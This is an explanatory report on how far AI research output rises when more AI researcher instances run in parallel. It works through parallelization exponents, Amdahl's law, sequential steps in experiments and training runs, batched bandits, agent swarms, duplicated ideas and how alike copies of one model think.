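# How much research output rises when more AI researcher instances are added

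## What changes when more AI researcher instances are added

An AI researcher is an AI model that proposes ideas, writes the code for experiments, runs them and interprets the results. An instance is one running copy of the model. Many instances can run at the same time from one set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so a developer with one working AI researcher can get a second by starting another copy. Starting a copy takes little computing power compared with training. The computing power used to train a frontier model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words per second, according to a rough calculation in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by the research organization Forethought.

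Doubling the number of AI researcher instances doesn't necessarily double research output, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and buildings can make at least twice as many of the same goods, but two research teams that do the same work produce two copies of one blueprint, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only to the extent that someone can split the research into different useful tasks, run them in parallel and combine the results.

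Some of the output that added instances could produce is lost to sequential steps, duplicated work and coordination. Some steps depend on the result of an earlier step, so extra instances cannot start them sooner. Instances that do not know what the others are working on find the same thing twice. Splitting up the work, sharing updates and merging results also take effort that produces no research itself.

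### More instances, faster instances, longer runs

A developer with more computing power for AI labor can run more instances. It can also make each instance faster, with quicker chips or a leaner version of the model, so that the same work takes less wall-clock time (elapsed time, rather than the summed working time of all instances). Or it can let each instance reason longer and check its work more before submitting it. Developers can trade these options against each other to some extent. For example, if an efficiency gain halves the cost of running a model, a developer can run twice as many copies for the same money, or run faster ones.

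The number of AI researcher instances means little without an estimate of how much useful work each one does in a day. Reasoning models do better when each copy thinks for longer, and the first AI systems to match human experts across all of AI research may need to think for a long time. In Forethought's illustration, an instance thinks for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second, so ten million instances equal only a few thousand people.

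Speed is a convenient unit for comparing larger teams with faster researchers. The speed-equivalent of a larger team is the factor by which a single researcher, or the original team, would have to speed up to match its output. If 100 instances achieve in a month what one instance would achieve in a month by running ten times as fast, they have a speed-equivalent of ten. Someone choosing between the 100 instances and a model that runs ten times as fast only needs to compare prices, because the output is the same.

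### What counts as output

How much output rises depends on how output is measured. Suppose that one instance has a 10% chance of solving a given problem, and that ten instances try it independently. The expected number of correct solutions rises tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, while the chance of getting at least one correct solution rises 6.5-fold, from 10% to 65%. With a hundred instances, the expected number rises tenfold again, but the chance of at least one correct solution rises only from 65% to nearly 100%.

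Counting results (papers, patches, solved tasks) tends to overstate the return from adding instances, because the ninth correct solution to a problem adds almost nothing to the first. Looking only at the best result has a different weakness, since that result depends on how much the attempts differ from one another. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) quotes William Petty's 1682 argument that an ingenious person is more likely to be found among 4 million people than among 400. Petty's argument applies only partly to today's copies of one model because, as Trammell notes, they differ far less than people do.

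Growth models measure progress per unit of time instead. For AI software, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tracks algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one simple version of that measure, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled about nine and a half times in seven years, or once every nine months. A claim that extra researchers would "triple the pace of research" can then be checked, because it means that efficiency would double every three months.

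### The power law

Economists have studied the same question for decades, with people in place of instances. Several growth models from around 1990 implied that more researchers would mean a permanently higher growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialized economies contradicted this, and proposed a modified model that has since become standard. In the notation of Jones's 2004 chapter it reads:

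new ideas per unit of time = ν × H^λ × A^φ

H is the number of researchers, adjusted for their skill. A is the stock of ideas already found, and ν is a scaling constant. The exponent φ (phi) describes how the existing stock helps or hinders the search for new ideas. The parallelization exponent, λ (lambda), is the one that matters when adding instances. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the new ideas produced from a given stock. Jones thought a value below 1 was plausible because researchers may duplicate each other's work.

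If nothing else changes, N times the researchers bring N^λ times the progress:

| λ | Progress with ten times the researchers | Gain from one doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | +100% |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times | +62% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | +41% |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | +32% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | +15% |

Each figure in the middle column can also be read as a speedup of the original team. At λ = 0.5, ten times as many researchers match the original team working 3.2 times as fast, and a nine-month doubling time for AI software would shrink to a little under three months. Matching a tenfold speedup takes 27 times as many instances at λ = 0.7, 100 times at 0.5, about 320 times at 0.4 and 100,000 times at 0.2. The choice of λ matters more as the increase in researchers gets larger. Using 0.7 instead of 0.4 doubles the estimate for ten times as many researchers and quadruples it for a hundred times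 as many.

The marginal return can mean the extra output from one more instance or from one more doubling of instances. Under a power law with an exponent λ below 1, each doubling raises output by the same percentage, but each added instance contributes less than the one before. Its contribution is λ times the average output per instance, which also falls as the team grows. At λ = 0.5, for example, 100 instances produce ten times as much as one instance working alone. That averages a tenth of the lone instance's output each, and the 101st adds only about a twentieth. A laboratory that judges by average output per instance will therefore keep adding instances after the cost of another exceeds the value of what it adds.

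λ is what economists call an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay the same. It need not be constant. Cunningham and colleagues let it vary, and Trammell argues that there is a limit to how much research effort can be useful at any one time. A value of λ measured on teams of ten to fifty instances is therefore a guess when applied to ten thousand.

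Growth economists call the effect that pulls λ below 1 "stepping on toes." As *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999) explains, more research effort at any point in time brings more duplication, which lowers the average productivity of research. The duplication may be accidental, as when two researchers independently discover the same improvement in inkjet printing, or deliberate, as when firms race each other to a patent. An organization that directs all its own instances has no reason to make them race, so deliberate duplication should mostly disappear within it, though rival companies can still race. Accidental duplication could well get worse, since instances of one model share the same biases and may try the same idea unless they are directed otherwise.

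*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which applies this kind of formula to AI companies, describes the exponent λ as "a potential parallelization penalty", and forecasters often use the phrase in the same way. "A parallelization penalty of 0.7" therefore usually means that λ is 0.7, so doubling the number of researchers brings 62% more progress. It does not mean that 70% of the extra work is wasted. A higher λ means a milder penalty, and a λ of 1 means no penalty.

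### Four causes of a shortfall

Progress can increase more slowly than the number of researchers because they work in parallel, because ideas get harder to find, because experiment compute runs short, or because the added researchers are less able. λ should include only the losses from working in parallel.

A thought experiment isolates those losses by comparing ten instances that work for one month with one instance that works for ten months from the same starting point. Both use ten instance-months, but the single instance can build each step on the last, can't duplicate another instance's work and doesn't need to coordinate. The parallel loss is how much less the ten instances achieve than the single instance. At λ = 0.5, it is about two thirds of the single instance's output.

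Ideas also get harder to find as a field advances, and this would happen even if a single researcher did all the work in order. Jones compares it to fishing in a pond, where each catch makes the next one harder. He uses φ for the net of this effect and "standing on shoulders", the help that old discoveries give to new ones. Jones treats ideas as getting harder to find when φ is below 0, which means a researcher finds fewer new ideas as the stock grows. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* puts the threshold at φ = 1 instead, because it counts ideas as proportional improvements, such as a further 10% gain in efficiency.

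A toy model from Forethought helps distinguish λ from φ. One AI system writes one paper a month, and after two months its two papers have made the software efficient enough for the same hardware to run two systems. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two systems need three months, and progress slows down. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up. The model assumes that two systems write twice as many papers as one (λ = 1), so these cases differ only in how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.5 instead, the two systems write about 1.4 papers a month and need 2.1 months to write three papers, so progress slows down even in the second case. For progress to speed up in that case, λ must be above about 0.58.

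It is hard to separate λ from φ using historical data. In Jones's model, the stock of ideas on a steady growth path depends on the number of researchers raised to the power λ/(1 − φ), so long-run data can identify that ratio but not λ itself. For example, the ratio is 1 when λ = 1 and φ = 0, and also when λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.6. Forecasters call this ratio the return to research, or r. If r is above 1, fully automated software research accelerates itself. But an organization that knows r still can't tell how much more research output it would get next month from ten times as many instances, because that depends on λ.

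A shortage of experiment compute also limits how much extra instances add. Experiment compute is the computing power that runs the experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues list it as a possible bottleneck separate from the computing power that runs the AI researchers. If the number of instances grows but experiment compute doesn't, the instances have to wait for it, and from outside the shortfall looks just like a low λ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* separates the two effects by combining research compute K and cognitive labor L into one quantity of effective research effort, F(K, L), and then raising F to the power λ. F doubles when both inputs double, but rises by less when only the instances do. For example, if F were the square root of KL and λ were 0.7, doubling the instances would bring 27% more progress, compared with 62% if experiment compute doubled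 too.

The exponent λ applies to different inputs in different papers, so anyone who borrows a value needs to check which input it belongs to. Jones and Williams apply it to research spending, which covers both scientists and laboratory equipment, while Jones applies it to skilled labor alone.

A human field that grows tenfold in a few years probably also has to take on people with less talent or training, which lowers output per person even if nobody duplicates anyone else's work. Jones's formula accounts for this by including researchers' skill as well as their number. Forethought warns that a change in the average quality of researchers may have distorted an estimate for computer vision that uses only the number of researchers in the field as its input. Instances of one model are all equally able, so an exponent estimated from human headcounts may be too pessimistic for AI. But the exponent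 may also be too optimistic, because people bring different habits of thought to a problem and copies mostly do not. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have needed longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

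## Finding the research steps that must happen in sequence

Drawing a research program as a graph shows how far extra instances can shorten it. Each step is a point labeled with the time it takes, and an arrow runs from one step to another if the later step needs the earlier one's result. The program's serial depth is the largest total time along any path, and the program can't finish in less time than that, however many instances are added.

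Suppose a team wants to improve a training method. It builds a test setup (3 days), tries eight separate changes (10 days each), combines the ones that worked (10 days) and confirms the result in a large run (14 days). One instance working alone takes 107 days. Eight instances can try the eight changes at the same time, which leaves a chain of 3 + 10 + 10 + 14 = 37 days, so the program finishes 2.9 times as fast. A ninth instance can't shorten the chain, but it could try a ninth change, and the team would learn more in the same 37 days.

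The hard part is deciding which steps actually depend on earlier ones. Two experiments that compete for the same chips don't depend on each other, since more chips would let them run at the same time. A step that would benefit from an earlier result but doesn't require it can start without it, at the risk of some wasted work. The number of sequential steps also depends on the level of detail, since a step listed as one item in a project plan, such as a training run, contains its own sequence of steps.

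### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl published an argument about parallel computing that gives a quick estimate without a full graph. It divides the work into a fraction s that must happen in sequence and a remainder that any number of workers can share perfectly. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies the resulting law to AI agents:

speedup with N instances = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

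A project that would take one instance 100 days might include 20 days of sequential work. Ten instances could do the other 80 days of work in 8 days and finish the project in 28, which is 3.6 times as fast. A hundred instances would finish in 20.8 days, or 4.8 times as fast. The speedup can't exceed 5 times no matter how many instances the organization adds, because the sequential work still takes 20 days.

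| Sequential share of the work | 10 instances | 100 instances | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

Real projects usually fall short of these figures because the remaining work can't be divided perfectly. In the training-method example, the steps that must happen in sequence take 27 of the 107 days, or about a quarter, so Amdahl's law gives a limit of 4. The actual limit is 2.9, because testing a single change still takes ten days.

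The law also differs from a power law with a constant λ. If 20% of the work is sequential, going from one instance to ten corresponds to a λ of 0.55, while going from ten to a hundred corresponds to only 0.13. A forecaster who estimates λ from small teams on a project like this will greatly overestimate the output of large ones.

All of this applies to a project of fixed size. Liang mentions Gustafson's law (1988) as a counterpoint, under which an organization can use extra workers to take on more problems in the same time instead of finishing one problem sooner. The additional problems count as output if the goal is many separate efficiency gains, but not if it is one result at the end of a long chain.

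### One experiment, step by step

Suppose an AI experiment takes 2 days to design, 3 to code, 4 to run and 1 to analyze. Each step needs the one before, so the serial depth is 10 days. Ten instances can complete ten such experiments in 10 days if they have enough chips, but they can't complete a single experiment any faster. If each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, five of them take 50 days however many instances the organization has.

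Faster instances shorten the chain, though they may cost more for the same amount of work. If thinking and coding go 50 times as fast, those 6 days shrink to about 3 hours. The run still takes 4 days, so each experiment takes 4.1 days and five in a row take about 21. Speeding up thinking and coding further would save almost no time, because the run now accounts for 97% of the total.

The simulation behind AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress from 2025, splits up experiments in much the same way. In *Pseudocode for the model*, each experiment consists of experiment design, software design, programming, running time and analysis. As AI improves, every part gets faster except the running time, which only better monitoring can shorten. The simulation represents the whole company as ten research teams. A team can prepare a new experiment while its earlier ones are running, as long as fewer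 than three are running.

Under these rules, a team working on 10-day experiments like the one above would finish one every 6 days, because it can design and code the next while the last one runs. If it thought and coded 50 times as fast, it would finish three every 4.1 days. Its output would rise 4.4-fold, although each experiment would be completed only 2.4 times as fast. The limit of three experiments running at once would then cap the team's output. According to a footnote to the pseudocode, this limit should probably increase over time.

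In the simulation, however, no experiment has to wait for another's discovery. Teams draw candidates at random from a pool of 10,000 and pick the best of their draw, and each completed experiment multiplies algorithmic efficiency by its own factor. If real improvements build on one another, the simulation overstates what teams can achieve in parallel.

### Sequential steps inside a training run

The 4 days of running time also contain steps that must happen in sequence. A language model learns in small steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to change the model's weights to reduce its prediction error (the loss), and make the change. The next step starts from the changed weights, so it can't begin until the current one finishes. For a given amount of text, larger batches mean fewer steps, and more chips can process a larger batch in the same time.

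Increasing the batch size helps much less beyond a point called the critical batch size. Each piece of text gives a noisy estimate of the best change to the model's weights. Averaging over more text reduces the noise, but once the estimate is good enough, more text hardly changes it. Larger batches then use more text for the same improvement.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size for two OLMo open language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. From saved points in the original training runs, they trained short branches with different batch sizes on 2 billion tokens (word fragments) each and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. The critical size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and leveled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens.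 Even if every batch were that large, training on 600 billion tokens would take about 36,000 sequential steps. By starting with small batches and doubling the batch size as the critical size grew, Merrill and colleagues trained the smaller model with 43% fewer steps and a slightly lower final loss.

Longer training runs also require more sequential steps. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula from earlier measurements in which the critical batch size grows with the amount of training text raised to the power 0.47. The number of steps at that batch size therefore grows with the amount of text raised to the power 0.53, so ten times as much text requires 3.4 times as many sequential steps, even with unlimited chips. A run takes about 2,600 steps for 1 billion tokens and 37,000 for 152 billion.

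The formula probably doesn't hold for every training method. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a model trained on 10.4 billion tokens reached almost the same loss with batches of 2 million tokens as with batches of 256,000, which cuts the number of steps from about 40,000 to 5,000. The formula gives a critical batch size of only 1.2 million tokens for that run. Part of the difference may come from different thresholds for a noticeable rise in loss. But if better training methods do raise the critical size, research can also reduce the number of training steps that must happen in sequence.

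### When a few rounds of feedback are enough

Many research questions are a choice among known options, such as which of fifty data mixtures gives the best model. Mathematicians study these choices as multi-armed bandit problems, after a nickname for slot machines. A player has T tries on several machines with unknown average payoffs and wants to minimize regret, which is the loss compared with playing the best machine every time. The player ordinarily sees each result before choosing again, but in the batched version sees results only at the end of each round, as an organization does when it launches many experiments at once.

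A batched player can match the regret of a sequential player, who sees each result before the next try, up to a constant factor with a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of tries, T. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) presents a simple algorithm whose regret with B rounds is at most about T^(1/B) times the best a sequential player can achieve, ignoring constants. For a million tries, this factor is 1,000 with two rounds, 10 with six rounds and less than 3 with fourteen.

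*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) shows that on the order of log log T rounds are enough for a player who only wants to limit worst-case regret over T tries. For a million tries, log log T is less than 3. Kalkanlı and Özgür's *Batched Thompson Sampling* (2021) proves similar results for Thompson sampling, a widely used method that picks each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. Their version works even if the number of tries isn't known in advance.

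A few rounds are enough because the player can eliminate many options at once, starting with the clearly bad ones after a small first round. Halving the difference between two options roughly quadruples the tries needed to tell them apart, so each round can be several times larger than the last, and a handful of rounds can use up a very large number of tries. Having too few rounds still worsens results, and *Batched bandit problems* (2015) notes that clinical trials often have far fewer than log T rounds, where T is the total number of tries.

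These theorems assume a fixed list of options, but research results often add options that nobody could have listed before. An instance can't test an idea that depends on a discovery no one has made, so if ten discoveries each depend on the previous one, reaching the tenth takes at least ten rounds of testing. Parallel search can shorten each round. If each discovery is hidden among 1,000 candidates, a thousand instances need ten rounds, while a single instance might need 10,000 tests in a row. More than a thousand instances would still need ten rounds.

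### Shortening the chain

Organizations can sometimes shorten a chain if they accept some waste. For example, they can test an idea on a small model before trying it on a large one. Merrill and colleagues found that the critical batch size followed a similar course in both of their models, which suggests that small runs can inform large ones. Each of their branches used only 0.3% of the full training budget. If a proxy is wrong, however, the work built on it is wasted. Many developers had used the gradient noise scale, a measure of how much the learning signal varies between examples, as a proxy for the critical batch size. For the OLMo models, its estimates were too low by several orders of magnitude.

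Stopping weak runs early saves running time but discards some that would have recovered. Merrill and colleagues expected the loss to jump right after they changed the batch size and then settle, so they trained each branch for 2 billion tokens before comparing them. If they had compared the branches sooner, they might have rejected batch sizes that work.

Extra instances can also start the next step before the current result is in. In the 10-day experiment, design and coding take the first 5 days. If other instances prepare a follow-up for each plausible result during the run, two experiments take 15 days instead of 20. With four plausible results, three of the four preparations are wasted. Starting all four follow-ups on the first day would cut the total to 10 days, but would waste three runs as well as three preparations.

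The number of experiments needed grows quickly as instances look further ahead. With four plausible results at every stage, there are 4 possible second experiments, 16 third, 64 fourth and 256 fifth. Completing a chain of five experiments in the time of one would therefore take 341 experiments, of which 336 would be wasted. That is a fivefold speedup for 341 times the work, equivalent to a λ of 0.28. Instances that are good at predicting results could run fewer experiments by skipping the unlikely branches.

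### Critical steps in agent swarms

Some developers of AI agents now measure serial depth directly. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a main agent that can divide a task among subagents. The work proceeds in stages, and at each stage the main agent waits for the slowest subagent. The report measures the time a task takes in "critical steps":

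critical steps = sum over all stages of (main agent's steps + steps of the longest-running subagent)

Suppose the main agent uses one step to launch four subagents, which take 10, 10, 10 and 40 steps. The total is 71 steps, and the critical steps are 41. Launching ten more subagents of 10 steps each raises the total to 171, but the critical steps stay at 41. Dividing the 40-step job evenly among four subagents instead keeps the total at 71 and reduces the critical steps to 11.

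The Kimi Team limited training by critical steps instead of total steps, so the main agent gained little from subagents that didn't shorten the longest branch. The team also added a reward for launching subagents, which kept the main agent from doing everything itself, and a reward for finished subtasks, which discouraged it from launching subagents without dividing the task usefully. Both rewards fell to zero over the course of training, leaving only the reward for the final result.

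On WideSearch, a benchmark for gathering information from many sources, the swarm reached a given accuracy 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. The speedup was largest at the highest accuracy. These are Moonshot's own results, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that the company has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

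The gain from parallel work looks much smaller on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, ran several models in one multi-agent setup and found that the total steps were only 1.35 to 1.71 times the critical steps. Even this ratio overstates the gain, because it ignores communication and slow tools, and redundant subagents increase it. For the model Ling-3-Flash, the ratio was 1.69 before Wu and colleagues trained it, yet its accuracy was 58% with subagents and 59% without them.

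The length of the chain also depends on how well the agents divide and report their work. Wu and colleagues trained the agents together in two ways and found that they needed 244 critical steps per question when training took the usefulness of each subagent's report into account, compared with 323 when every agent received the same credit for the team's result. More reliable reports may have spared the main agent some follow-up searches, but Wu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

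### Is AI research deep or wide?

People who forecast AI progress disagree about the shape of the graph for AI research as a whole. In one forum discussion, a participant described two camps. One pictures a deep, narrow graph, in which faster workers barely speed up progress. The other pictures a wide graph, in which anyone with enough compute can work around a slow step, and expects progress to go about five times as fast. The participant suggested building toy models to see how the ratio of width to depth affects the speedup. Someone else doubted that such models would add much to the existing evidence from how parallel AI research already is and what economists have typically found.

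A toy model can't be used to determine how much adding researchers raises output while nobody knows how many research steps can run in parallel and how many must happen in sequence. The number of projects that companies already run in parallel is also weak evidence, because a company with hundreds of researchers will find work for all of them, whether or not that work shortens the longest chain of sequential steps. Studying whether researchers could have made past improvements independently of one another would be more informative.

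Soares (2022), in *a note about differential technological development*, argued that research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, partly needs a lot of serial time. In his simplified model, the problem takes 1,000 person-years, of which 900 can be split into parallel pieces of five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that can run at the same time but take 25 years each, however many people help. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Work that brings AGI two years closer leaves too little time to finish the 25-year pieces, even if it completes all 900 parallel person-years. Soares used the model to argue against alignment research that also speeds up AI development.

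The maximum speedup in this model is 40, because the longest chain of sequential work takes 25 of the 1,000 years. Slow work makes up a tenth of the total, but its four pieces can be done in parallel. Treating all of it as sequential would incorrectly give a maximum of 10 under Amdahl's law, so an estimate of the sequential share should include only the work on the longest chain.

Soares expects some pieces of the research to take decades because they need new concepts. He thinks a researcher would struggle to arrive at something like general relativity without spending years rethinking the basic ideas. In his reading of the history of science, fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, which a new generation then replaces. He thinks observing how existing AI models behave is much easier to do in parallel.

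One commenter objected that the argument's examples all come from mathematics and theory, while engineering is much easier to do in parallel, as the speedup of technology in wartime shows. A defender replied that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew what a solution would involve, and large numbers of engineers could help only after someone had worked that out. Another commenter argued that prioritizing sequential work makes less sense if institutions allocate researchers badly, or if only the results of parallel work can show where researchers should go. Others expected AI to improve more slowly near human level, in which case imperfect alignment methods might be good enough for each generation of AI to help align the next.

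Soares offers the 25 years as an illustration and gives no method for estimating it. For AI researchers, the length of the delay would also depend on its cause. Instances that think at 50 times human speed could get through 25 years of pure thought in six months. If progress has to wait for a generation with fresh concepts, extra copies of an existing model may not help, because they all start with the same concepts. The organization might have to train a new model.

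In Liang's model, the sequential part of research is human judgment. A task consists of many decisions, and a person has to make a fraction ν (nu) of them because the AI cannot infer what people want. People also have to check the output and correct mistakes. A better AI reduces the human effort per decision, but total human effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task. If 10% of scientific work is sequential human insight, AI can speed up science at most tenfold, no matter how many agents do the rest.

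The model rests on five assumptions, and Liang considers what would happen if each of them failed:

| Assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|
| Decisions are independent | One general instruction settles many decisions, which may greatly reduce human effort |
| Each decision is either novel or routine | The boundary becomes less sharp, but effort stays proportional to task size |
| People must inspect the output | Automatic tests or formal proofs can reduce checking to a fixed cost |
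| People supply the goals | An AI that sets its own goals falls outside the model |
| The AI does not learn during a task | Effort spent on instructions may grow only with the logarithm of task size |

The assumption that people supply the goals matters most for automated research. An AI researcher that proposes its own ideas and judges its own results would need much less human input than the model allows for.

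Human effort that grows in proportion to a task is also not necessarily sequential. If a thousand decisions need human judgment but don't depend on one another, ten people can share them. Liang's extension of the model to teams allows for this, and with the best team size, wall-clock time grows only with the square root of the task's size. His stronger claim, that new insights must come one after another, is an added assumption that does not follow from the model. If it is true and the insights have to come from people, adding instances or making them faster can't speed up that part of the work. If AI systems can produce the insights, faster instances help, but adding more still doesn't. In Liang's example, a system that thinks 100 times as fast as a human researcher gets through a year of sequential insights in a few days.

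## Estimating how much parallel work is duplicated

Instances working in parallel may choose the same work. Suppose a team has 100 equally promising ideas and 100 instances, and each instance independently picks one idea at random. Each instance has a 99% chance of passing over any particular idea, so the chance that all 100 pass over it is 0.99^100, or 37%. On average, the team tries 63 different ideas, and the other 37 instances repeat ideas already being tried. If somebody assigns a different idea to each instance, the team tries all 100.

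With M equally promising ideas and N instances that choose independently, the team can expect to try this many ideas:

M × (1 − (1 − 1/M)^N)

Small teams lose little to repetition. Ten instances try, on average, 9.6 of the 100 ideas. But 200 instances try only 87, and doubling the team from 100 to 200 raises the number of ideas tried by 37%, which corresponds to a λ of 0.45. Growing the team from one instance to 100 corresponds to a λ of 0.90.

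Instances duplicate more work when they agree about which ideas look best. If ten of the 100 ideas attract 80% of the choices, 100 instances try only about 28 different ideas, the ten popular ones and 18 of the other 90.

Repeating an attempt can be useful, since a bug can make an instance fail at a good idea. If an attempt at a good idea works half the time, a second attempt raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%, so it adds half as much as the first. A team might reasonably put several instances on its most promising idea before trying its least promising one.

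A small pilot can show how much repetition to expect. An organization could ask 50 instances for one proposal each, group the proposals by content and calculate how often two randomly chosen proposals contain the same idea. If 5% of pairs match, the instances behave as if they were choosing among 20 equally popular ideas, however many ideas exist. The share of proposals that occur only once, known as the Good–Turing estimate, roughly estimates the chance that the next instance will propose something new. If 12 of the 50 proposals occur only once, that chance is about 24%.

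### When only the best result counts

Even if an organization assigns each instance a different idea, each further attempt adds less when only the best result will be used. If the quality of attempts follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 independent attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. Ninety more attempts add 1.0 standard deviation, and the next 900 add only 0.7.

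Correlation between the attempts reduces the gain further. The quality of each attempt can be split into a part that all attempts share, such as a blind spot of the underlying model, and a part of its own. Picking the best attempt can only exploit the differences between attempts. If the correlation is ρ (rho), those differences have a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ) times the original, and the gain from picking the best shrinks by the same factor. At a correlation of 0.5 the factor is 0.71:

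| Attempts | Gain from picking the best, independent attempts | Gain at a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

A thousand attempts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about as much as 55 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.9, they are worth about as much as four.

These figures depend on the assumption that results are normally distributed, which makes extremely good ones very rare. In some fields, a few ideas are worth far more than all the others. If ideas twice as valuable are only four times as rare, each tenfold increase in attempts makes the best result about 3.2 times as valuable. An organization that expects its gains to come from rare breakthroughs has more reason to add instances than one looking for the best setting of a known method.

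Gans and Gius, in *More Paths or More Contrast?*, analyze how to choose which approaches to test when the approaches are related. If nobody knows whether a family of approaches works at all, testing a second approach from that family partly repeats the first test. Under some conditions, it is then best to test exactly two sharply contrasting approaches. When the approaches all work and the task is to rank them, a larger budget favors testing more of them.

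### Parallel projects and trials in sequence

Economists studied this problem long before AI. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) built a mathematical model of how many competing projects to run in the early, cheaper stages of a development program before choosing one. The work was for the RAND Corporation's study of research policy in the US Air Force. According to Nelson, parallel projects make most sense when the technical advance is large, when nobody can tell which design is best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

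The best-of-N figures show why these conditions matter. Suppose the values of possible designs have a standard deviation of $20 million and a prototype reveals a design's value. A second prototype adds $11 million to the expected value of the best design, a third adds $5.6 million and a fourth adds $3.7 million. If each prototype costs $5 million, the Air Force should build three. It should build five if the standard deviation doubles, or ten if the standard deviation stays at $20 million but each prototype costs $1 million. An AI developer faces a similar choice when it can test training methods on small models before committing to one expensive training run.

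In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2007) reviewed Nelson's findings and his own earlier work, and tested how much the best strategy depends on the assumptions. He found that more approaches are worth supporting when success would bring larger benefits and when any single approach is less likely to succeed. In what he calls a dartboard experiment, where the main uncertainty is how valuable a result will be and the values are skewed, the best number of trials rises as the cost per trial falls.

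Scherer also compared purely parallel work with combinations of parallel and sequential trials. The combinations were more profitable, but having more than two rounds of trials made little further difference. An example with 20 approaches shows the pattern. Each takes a month and has a 10% chance of success, and work stops after the first month in which one succeeds. Every schedule in the table has the same 88% chance of finding an approach that works:

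| Schedule | Average duration | Average number of approaches the team pays for |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 at once | 1 month | 20 |
| Two rounds of 10 | 1.3 months | 13.5 |
| Four rounds of 5 | 2.1 months | 10.7 |
| One at a time | 8.8 months | 8.8 |

Splitting the work into two rounds saves 6.5 approaches and takes about ten days longer on average. Trying them one at a time saves only another 4.7 and takes more than six times as long. An earlier paper, *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966), analyzed how such schedules shorten the expected time to a solution when there are many approaches and each is unlikely to work. For AI researchers, the result suggests launching large batches and pausing at least once to read the results.

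A single organization is also better placed to spread its experiments across different approaches. *If You Had One Shot* compares markets in which many firms run one experiment each with markets in which fewer firms run several. A firm with one experiment tends to choose the most promising approach, so these firms crowd into the same approaches. A firm with several experiments spreads them out because experiments within one approach tend to fail together. In drug development data, one more experiment per firm was associated with an increase of over three standard deviations in the variety of biological targets. A one-standard-deviation increase in variety raised the chance that at least one experiment reached clinical trials by 26 percentage points. AI instances that each try to find the best result on their own resemble the firms with one experiment, even if they all belong to one company.

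### How alike copies of one model think

The best-known measurement of repetition in AI research ideas comes from Si, Yang and Hashimoto's *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research. The prompt included the titles of all earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them. A program then converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared it with every earlier idea on the topic. An idea counted as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier one was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same.

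Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or 5%, were not duplicates. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch, and the total number of distinct ideas leveled off, so generating more would have added almost none. Even so, 79 researchers in blind reviews rated the model's best ideas as more novel than ideas by 49 human experts. An organization can therefore learn little about what it will get from thousands of instances by judging a few selected ideas.

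The true share of distinct ideas may have been higher than 5%. The program compared each idea with all earlier ones, so false matches add up. If only one in a thousand pairs of different ideas scored above 0.8, an original idea would have a 63% chance of matching at least one of 1,000 earlier ideas. Si and colleagues chose the threshold by inspecting pairs of ideas, but they did not measure how often 4,000 human ideas would match one another.

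*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes repetition in product design, where one list of ten fitness products looks inventive, but lists from a hundred fresh sessions keep featuring the same needs and products.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured repetition across more than 70 language models. Each model gave 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from chatbot users, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor, with settings that encourage variety. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

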